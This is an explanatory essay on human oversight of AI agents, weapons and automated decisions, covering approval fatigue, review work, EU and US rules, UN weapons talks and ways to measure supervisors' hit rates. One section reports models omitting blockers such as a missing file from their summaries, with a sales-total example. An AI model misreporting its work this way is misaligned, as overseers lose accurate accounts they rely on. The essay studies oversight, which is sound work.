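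Anthropic's experiment supports part of their case. A fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what approval fatigue would produce. The experiment doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, because that would require following the same people for months. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is weak evidence in the other direction, although nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

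Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but doubt that these will solve the problem, because a tired person is unlikely to read them.

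Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are practical. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the user makes one considered decision instead of thirty hurried ones. Software can check whatever needs no judgement. Organisations can give oversight to people who don't benefit from the approval, which is sensible for payments but hard to arrange when the user and the overseer are the same person. Mitchell and colleagues would also track signs such as falling review times, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it against staff.

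The evidence now supports letting software do most of the checking for dangerous commands. People can then pay more attention to plans and messages to outsiders, where a classifier is more likely to lack the relevant fact.

### Reading the record afterwards

Reviewing conversations afterwards lets a few people supervise a system that talks to many. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany for three months. An AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

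The tutors found the workload manageable but called the work "boring" and "like a chore". They also doubted, with good reason, that their comments changed anything. The comments changed the assistant only once, in week nine, when the researchers used them to revise its instructions.

At the same time, the researchers changed the tutors' screen so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best, but after about three weeks with the new version, they still weren't sure that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a system that doesn't change in response to reviewers' comments.

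The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and acceptable in another. Nobody had decided what the assistant should do, such as how strong a hint to give, and the researchers argue that the people running a system must make that choice and take responsibility for it. A company that asks staff to flag "inappropriate" emails from an agent would likewise have to define what is appropriate.

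The study had eight participants and did not count the errors they caught or missed, so it is evidence about what review work is like but not about how well it protects anyone. Still, a bored reviewer who expects to be ignored has little reason to look carefully. The popular filter also carries a risk. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, far more than the tutors could read, and reviewers who pick the interesting ones may never open a dull conversation that contains a serious mistake. Also reviewing a random sample would reduce that risk.

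### When the agent reports on itself

A supervisor who doesn't watch every step usually relies on the agent's own summary of what it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models, released in November 2026, more often left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a model can behave better overall while giving its supervisor a less complete account.

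Suppose a manager asks an agent to total the sales of five regional offices, but one office's file is missing. The agent could add up the other four and present a neat total without breaking any rule. The manager wouldn't know the figure was wrong unless the agent mentioned the missing file or the manager already had a rough idea of the answer.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Other organisations could similarly require every report to list whatever the agent could not open, finish or verify. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it relies on the agent to follow the instruction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions. In the sales example, a simple program could detect that the task named five files and that the agent opened four.

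The same difficulty arises when people review an agent's plan before the work starts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Approving a plan is therefore safest when the software also keeps the agent to it, for instance by limiting which files the agent can change or whom it can email.

Agents can help supervisors by stopping to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely did it. Like a robotaxi that requests help, an agent asks only about doubts that it detects.

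### A correct message on the wrong day

Suppose a client in Osaka owes €80,000 to a Dutch company that sells packing machines. An AI agent in the company's accounts department chases late payments. On Monday morning it warns the client that deliveries will stop unless the money arrives within seven days. The sum, the due date and the contract clause are all correct. But the night before, the Dutch company's sales director agreed by telephone that payment could wait until Thursday, when the two companies are due to sign a much larger contract. The director has not written this down.

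| Arrangement | Last chance to catch the message | What the supervisor would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Before the agent starts work | That threats to stop deliveries can do harm, so they need approval |
| Approval of the plan | Before the agent starts on its list of late payers | That the Osaka client is on the list, and that the director made a promise |
| Approval of each message | Before the agent sends it | That the director made a promise |
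| Thirty-minute delay with a veto | Before the delay ends | About the promise, and that the message is waiting |
| Watching and interrupting | While the agent is still writing | About the promise, within a few seconds |
| Review on Friday | None for this message | About the promise, in order to explain the client's anger and change the rules |

An attentive accounts clerk in any of these roles could still let the message go out, because everything the clerk can check is correct. An automatic check would pass it for the same reason. The sales director could stop it, so the choice of approver matters more here than the choice between approval and veto. Cheng and Cheng treat whom to ask as a separate part of the design, in which the software chooses the person for each case based on people's roles. The company could send any message that threatens a client to whoever manages that client. If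 the agent writes forty reminders a month and five contain a threat, reviewing them would take the sales staff a few minutes. Writing the promise down would also help, because it would then be available to the clerk, the agent and an automatic check.

Messages to regulators also have deadlines. Suppose a regulator wants sales figures by 5 p.m., and the agent has the correct ones ready at 9 a.m. The company's lawyer has arranged to call the regulator at 3 p.m. to explain a sudden fall in sales, and wants the figures to arrive after that call. The lawyer is travelling. If the agent waits for the lawyer's approval, the figures may arrive late, but if it sends them unless the lawyer objects, they arrive before the explanation. The company can avoid both problems by naming a deputy who knows about the call and requesting approval in the morning, while there is still time to reach the lawyer or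 the deputy.

Many organisations have yet to settle how to supervise AI. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, from a national government ministry, said that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. Bosch and colleagues argue that oversight should match the authority an organisation gives the AI, and that more human oversight is not always better. By that standard, the clerk who sends reminders may be enough supervision for an agent that only drafts them, but an agent that can threaten a client in the company's name needs a supervisor who knows the client.

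## What laws and treaties require

The EU has two main rules on human supervision of software, and neither would cover the agent that threatened the client in Osaka. One protects individuals, not companies. The other applies only to a list of high-risk uses, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting job applications. An organisation can therefore choose its own arrangement for much office work. Where a rule applies, it may require that a person approve an action, have time to veto it, or only exercise judgement at an earlier stage, such as design or planning.

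### Decisions about loans and jobs

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The rule amounts to a requirement for human approval, because a person has to take part before the refusal takes effect.

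The exceptions are wide. An organisation may fully automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must still offer "the right to obtain human intervention" and let the person contest the result. The employee who reviews a complaint gets involved only after the original decision, so they are out of the loop for it, although they can often reverse it.

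An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the program recommends, a temptation Wilson and colleagues describe. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether someone will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's view, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank would not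 have known how the score worked.

So a human signature at the bank doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The court set no percentage for "strongly", but a bank whose clerks refuse 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores would have trouble arguing that the score was one factor among many. Its case would be stronger if its records showed clerks departing from the score for stated reasons, such as a new job the applicant is about to start.

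### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act demands a usable veto. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
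- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

This fits Baum and Laux's view that "human oversight" in the Act means a person on the loop. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

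The Act requires human approval in one case. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, and many of the likely users work in those fields.

All five abilities in the list concern the machine. An overseer can have every one of them without having any relevant information that the machine lacks. This is understandable, since the Act is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a company could comply with Article 14 and still have nobody who would notice an error of context.

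The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

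### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without Congress. *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), kept the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

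The phrase doesn't require a person in the loop or on it, and doesn't specify which decision needs judgement, or when. A commander could satisfy the directive by choosing each target, or just by deciding in the morning to send a weapon into an area where it will choose its own. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision was a missed chance to clear up this ambiguity.

The flexibility is sensible because a gun that shoots down rockets needs a different level of human judgement from a drone that hunts vehicles in a town, and a single rule would suit one of them badly. But there needs to be a test for what counts as "appropriate", or the officials who want a weapon can decide for themselves that its level of judgement qualifies.

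The directive sorts weapons by what they can do once someone has activated them. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the definitions.

| Category | What the weapon does | The person's role | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets or specific target groups an operator selected | In the loop for choosing the target, and often out of the loop after launch | No |
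| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets while an operator can override it | On the loop, if there is time to override | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous, without a supervisor | Selects and engages targets alone | Out of the loop after activation | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Lawyers often match these categories to in, on and out of the loop, as Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) did in *Out of the Loop*. The match is only approximate, because a "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back.

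The senior review covers a type of weapon rather than individual shots. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, they must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting requires a new review. Defences that shoot at incoming missiles to protect occupied bases and ships are exempt as long as an operator supervises them. This exemption is consistent with the argument for letting missile defences act by default.

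Other parts of the directive matter more than its famous phrase for catching errors of context. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get more input from an operator. The commander sets these limits in advance, and tighter limits leave less time for the situation to change. The controls must also show which actions are the operator's and which are the weapon's, and include clear procedures for switching functions off.

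The directive also requires that people be able to deactivate AI systems that show "unintended behavior". This covers malfunctions, but it is less clear whether it covers a weapon that works as its designers intended when the strike would wreck a negotiation.

The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, which recommends targets but fires nothing. The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to targets that people had selected, which would make them semi-autonomous at most and exempt from the senior review. So although the directive is the best-known rule on human judgement in weapons, it had little bearing on the Minab strike, the best-known recent failure of that judgement.

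### Anthropic and the 2027 defence bill

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum over limits on the military use of its models, as Grantham-Philips (2026) describes in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic would not let its models power fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the senior review. A contract for every lawful purpose could therefore include such weapons.

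According to Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, a presidential memorandum in June urged closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands and ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI. The 2023 directive dates from that administration. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since changed it, so anyone relying on its wording should check that it is still in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

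The Senate Armed Services Committee responded too, adding rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would write the directive's phrase and its review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by itself. It would also go beyond the directive. Weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators and include a way to intervene in or terminate an engagement. They would also have to give their operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The military would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

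That comes close to requiring a usable veto. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". But the committee also endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

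The veto's strength would depend on its qualifiers. The committee drew substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to understand a weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. It is unusual among these rules in mentioning context, but it requires supervision and a means of intervening only "when appropriate given system design", and only as far as practicable.

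Those qualifiers have a legitimate use, since nobody can sensibly supervise an interceptor that flies for eight seconds. But a broad reading would let engineers build a long-range weapon without a radio link and then argue that intervention doesn't suit its design. An exception based on flight time would be harder to abuse.

Kelly's bill also addresses problems that rules on autonomy usually ignore. Operators would have to keep practising target identification by hand and retrain after software updates. The bill would protect them from reprisal if they reported doubts about a system, which might have helped the officer who doubted the Belgrade coordinates. It would also create a Pentagon office for preventing civilian harm.

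The House of Representatives sought to address the gap around Maven. Its draft called for guidelines on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The advocacy group ARI objected that the draft did nothing to strengthen human oversight of the weapons themselves.

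None of this was law in early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. Negotiators can drop or soften anything that either chamber proposed, so the June wording shows what the committee wanted but does not bind the Pentagon. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has provisions that favour more autonomy, including sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on how much autonomy unmanned ships must have.

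### Nuclear launch

Governments come closest to agreeing that a person must approve a weapon's use when the weapon is nuclear. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Senate committee's text would bind the United States to a similar rule by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

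The statement by Biden and Xi is a political commitment, with no inspections and no definition of "the decision". It does not cover the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand. Petrov's warning system would have complied, since it only reported launches. The Senate text is also limited, as it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use.

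### The UN weapons talks

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without settling whether it would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its draft as of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening.

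The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the amount of judgement and control should suit the circumstances. It doesn't require anyone to notice a ceasefire or other context that a machine might miss. In January, the chair explained that his team had moved the phrase from a part that restated existing law to one on duties specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Some participants wanted the text to add that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

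By the time the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to put "human" before both nouns. The wording matters because a time limit or a geographic limit can provide a kind of control without any person watching.

Several governments read the requirement loosely. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't demand constant, direct human control throughout a weapon's use. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". On these readings, judgement at the planning stage could be enough, and the report isn't binding in any case.

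The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, settled two points of interpretation before the group adopted the report. The first was that whether a weapon qualifies depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended, so a ship's gun with an automatic mode seems to qualify even if its makers expected crews to use it by hand. The second was when a person has chosen a "specific group of targets". An officer who picks out a particular formation of trucks has done so, but one who tells a weapon to attack any truck of a certain type has left the choice to the weapon.

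Delegates disagreed about the report's value. The United States praised its paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Austria said a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said it lacked practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control, and France said the report's omissions included limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission.

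### The Geneva conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. They and most of the other governments present argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By mid-conference it counted 98 that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist.

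Russia holds that existing law covers these weapons. At the September meeting it accepted human control as an important element but wanted each state to choose the form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States favoured voluntary norms, more work on how existing law applies, and exchanges among states about their own practice.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions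 and restrictions was gone.

The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide later whether it should be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu has a point, since Russia, China and the United States had all accepted a common text in September. But as of December 2026, weapon designers have no new international duty to provide for human approval or a human veto.

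The campaigners want a treaty built on meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots (2025) pairs this with a call to "reject the automation of killing". The British organisation Article 36 brought the term into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Under the standard, a person must not only be present but also have the information, time and authority to decide. An officer with 20 seconds and no evidence would not meet it, because he or she would lack both time and information.

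No weapons treaty yet contains the standard of "meaningful human control". Critics can fairly object that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate". A treaty could make it much less vague by requiring that the officer can see the relevant facts, has time to read them and is allowed to refuse, because an inspector can check whether each condition was met in a particular case.

ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. An ordinary building would not qualify, because its status depends on who is using it. These limits would keep autonomous weapons away from many of the targets where context matters most, without relying on a supervisor to notice that context.

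### Does each attack need a human judgement?

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war already implicitly require a human to make the judgement in each decision to kill. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions offers some support. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A programmer who finished work two years before an attack cannot weigh the harm to civilians who happen to be there at the time, such as passengers on a bus crossing a targeted bridge.

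Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, took the other side in *Out of the Loop*. They argued that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but that most would be unlawful only if someone misused them. They wrote that a fully autonomous weapon is "never entirely human-free", because somebody programs it and somebody decides to use it in a particular place. On this view, human judgement in design, authorisation and planning can satisfy the law.

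They also expected military practice to move toward their position, because keeping a person in the loop takes a lot of staff, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and a slower force loses the initiative. They warned that a ban might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians. They also called a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That argument is now dated, since activists told the Associated Press in November that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflicts.

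Schmitt and Thurnher have a good argument from existing practice. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after the last human decision, and few lawyers think this makes it unlawful. Opponents can answer that the missile flies to a place somebody chose, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose among targets nobody has looked at.

Much then depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a drone patrols a valley all afternoon and destroys five trucks. If that is one attack, the officer who launched the drone exercised human judgement in it, and both sides can be satisfied. If it is five, four or five of them had no human judgement of their own. The chair's distinction between a formation and a type of truck would help here, but it comes from a non-binding text.

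### A target that changes after launch

Suppose a navy launches a drone at 2 p.m. to destroy a particular mobile radar on an enemy coast. The drone can search for six hours. At 3 p.m. mediators tell both governments that peace talks can begin at midnight if neither side attacks before then. The radar is still a military target, and hitting it would endanger no civilians.

The demand for human judgement in each attack helps here only if that judgement must continue until impact, because an officer already exercised it at 2 p.m. by choosing this radar and launching this drone. Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the attack would kill too many civilians. None of these conditions applies to the radar, because only the politics changed, and Article 57 doesn't mention politics.

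Schmitt and Thurnher's approach also permits the strike. Planners could have prevented it by limiting the search to 20 minutes, or by requiring the drone to renew its permission every half hour. The approach doesn't require either precaution, so the outcome depends on whether somebody foresaw the danger.

| Standard | Must anyone be able to stop the drone after 3 p.m.? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No. The drone is semi-autonomous because an officer selected the radar, and its time limit is whatever the commander intended |
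| Senate committee's June text | Yes, if the final law covers such a drone and keeps the duty to provide a way to intervene |
| UN experts' report | No, on Turkey's reading, and the report isn't binding |
| Human judgement in each attack | Only if the judgement has to continue until impact |
| Judgement in design, authorisation and planning | No |
| Meaningful human control | Yes, if it applies until impact |

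A veto after launch also needs a working radio link, which an enemy may jam. If the drone is set to turn back when it loses contact, jamming protects both the radar and the talks. If it is set to continue, the operator cannot stop the strike. Commanders have reason to prefer a drone that continues, because an enemy with a jammer could defeat one that turns back.

Short flights reduce the problem whatever the law requires. If the navy launches 40 such drones an hour and each flies for six hours, about 240 are in the air when the mediators call. With 20-minute flights, about 13 are. A headquarters might reach 13 operators in time, or it might accept that a few strikes will land, and warn the mediators.

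The navy can also fill the gap with its own rules of engagement, the orders that set when forces may fire. Unlike Article 57, these can take account of politics, for example by forbidding any attack during talks without an admiral's consent. But an operator with a perfect link and full authority will still let the drone continue if the foreign ministry hasn't told the navy about the call. Meaningful human control is the only standard in the table that explicitly requires the operator to have the information, and it doesn't specify who has to supply it.

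## Testing whether the supervision works

An organisation can meet most of these standards without knowing how many errors its supervisor would catch. Managers who want to find out often start with the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that the supervisor rejects. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further domestic violence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) reports that an outside audit found officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates for coding agents, this figure can't show whether the officers were carefully checking a good system or never checking at all.

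Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, and someone should stop 20 of them. A perfect supervisor stops exactly those 20, which is an override rate of 0.2%. A supervisor who stops 20 actions at random has the same override rate but a 96% chance of catching none of the errors.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Telling these supervisors apart requires two other figures. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong actions the supervisor stops. The *false alarm rate* is the share of right actions the supervisor stops. With a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the 10,000 actions divide as follows.

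| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right action | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |

Only about one in 18 of this supervisor's stops is correct. Even so, the supervisor does more good than harm if a wrong action is more than about 17 times as harmful as stopping a right one (200 ÷ 12). Decisions to board foreign ships would easily meet that condition, but restaurant recommendations probably wouldn't.

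A high hit rate alone proves little, and a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, because anyone can reach 100% by stopping everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as supervisors, describes a hit rate of 99% alongside a false alarm rate of 58%. At those rates, the supervisor in the example would block almost 5,800 sound actions to catch the 20 bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people work with AI, recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

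Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to object. It calls the ability d′ and the reluctance to object c:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The supervisor in the example has a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 0.9. The positive c means the supervisor tends to let things through. If a manager tells this supervisor to be stricter and c falls to zero, the hit rate rises to 88%, but needless stops rise from 200 to about 1,240. d′ stays the same because the supervisor is no better at telling errors from correct cases. Better information or more time per case might raise d′, so both d′ and c are worth calculating before and after any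 change.

Recording why the supervisor stopped each action also helps. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the requirement that the error violated. A clerk who blocks the threat to the client in Osaka because a name is misspelt has prevented the damage by luck, and would have let the threat through if the name had been spelt correctly.

### Planting known errors

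You can't calculate the hit rate from the ordinary record, because a missed error looks the same as a correct approval. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of past decisions and gives 10% as an example. In the worked example, a 10% sample of the approved actions has a 43% chance of containing none of the eight missed errors. If the sample did contain any, the auditor would still have to recognise them.

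An organisation can instead plant errors and check whether the supervisor catches them. Some airports use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A planted action must not be able to take effect. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands ensured this by changing only the text on the screen.

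If a supervisor catches all 29 of 29 planted errors, the result supports a hit rate above 90% with 95% confidence. If the true hit rate were only 90%, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. If the supervisor misses even one, the test needs more cases to support the same conclusion.

| Hit rate to demonstrate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
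| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Small tests are much less informative about mediocre supervisors. Someone who catches 18 of 30 planted errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

These figures hold only if the test resembles normal work. Testing someone on twenty-nine cases in one quiet morning reveals little about how well they perform at 4 a.m., so an organisation should spread the cases across shifts. It should also look at each person's results, because a team of ten can have an average hit rate of 90% even if one member catches nothing.

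Planting 29 errors among the 20 real ones also more than doubles how often the supervisor meets an error, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. The measured hit rate may therefore hold only while the planting continues, which is a good reason to continue it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may start working towards whatever the organisation measures. For example, reviewers whose pay depends on how they do on planted cases have reason to learn what those cases look like.

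### Testing for missed context

Testers can easily plant a technical fault, for example by changing a digit in a dose or moving a map coordinate. Planting a change in context, such as a ceasefire, is much harder. The news has to reach the supervisor the way real news would, and a false report in a real channel might lead somebody else to act on it. Testers also have to think of the situation in advance, but the argument that people catch context a machine misses is mostly about situations nobody foresaw.

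There may also be no agreed right answer. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed felt that judging the AI assistant's replies was "like giving an opinion". The EDPS advises organisations to give supervisors criteria for a good decision when a task has no objective answer. A test designer could also ask several experienced people to judge each case separately and use only the cases they agree on. Those cases will be the clearer ones, so the supervisor's score will probably overstate how well they supervise.

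*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* scores cancelling an action as a false alarm if the action breaks no written rule; the worker should instead consult whoever is entitled to decide. That is sensible in an office with time to wait for an answer, but a ship boarding may go ahead while a supervisor who only raised a concern is still waiting. A fairer test would count pausing the action and referring the decision as a success, and score outright cancellations separately.

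Exercises avoid the danger of false news because everyone knows the events are invented. An organiser can tell someone playing a diplomat about the ceasefire and see whether the news reaches the supervisor in time. If the news doesn't help, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a way to find out why, by distinguishing whether the supervisor had the information, whether they noticed it and how they interpreted it. A better data link fixes missing information but doesn't help a supervisor who read the news and didn't see why it mattered. People in an exercise also expect trouble, so they will probably do better than they would on an ordinary night.

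Records of near misses provide cases that no test designer would have thought of, such as a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo. The Arms Control Association reports that the US Senate committee's draft would create such a collection for autonomous weapons. To be useful for testing, each entry should include what made someone check, which the public accounts of the Chinese ship leave out. These records can't give a hit rate, because they include only the errors that somebody caught.

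Two reviewers who work separately on the same real cases can give a rough estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so those 10 are probably about half of all the errors, and the total is about 20. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers lack the same context, as the reviewers of the Belgrade target did.

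### Does adding a person improve results?

Wilson and colleagues support their doubts about adding a person by citing *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

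The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI classified birds with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Results also varied by type of task. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions (g = −0.27) and seemed to do better at creating content (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

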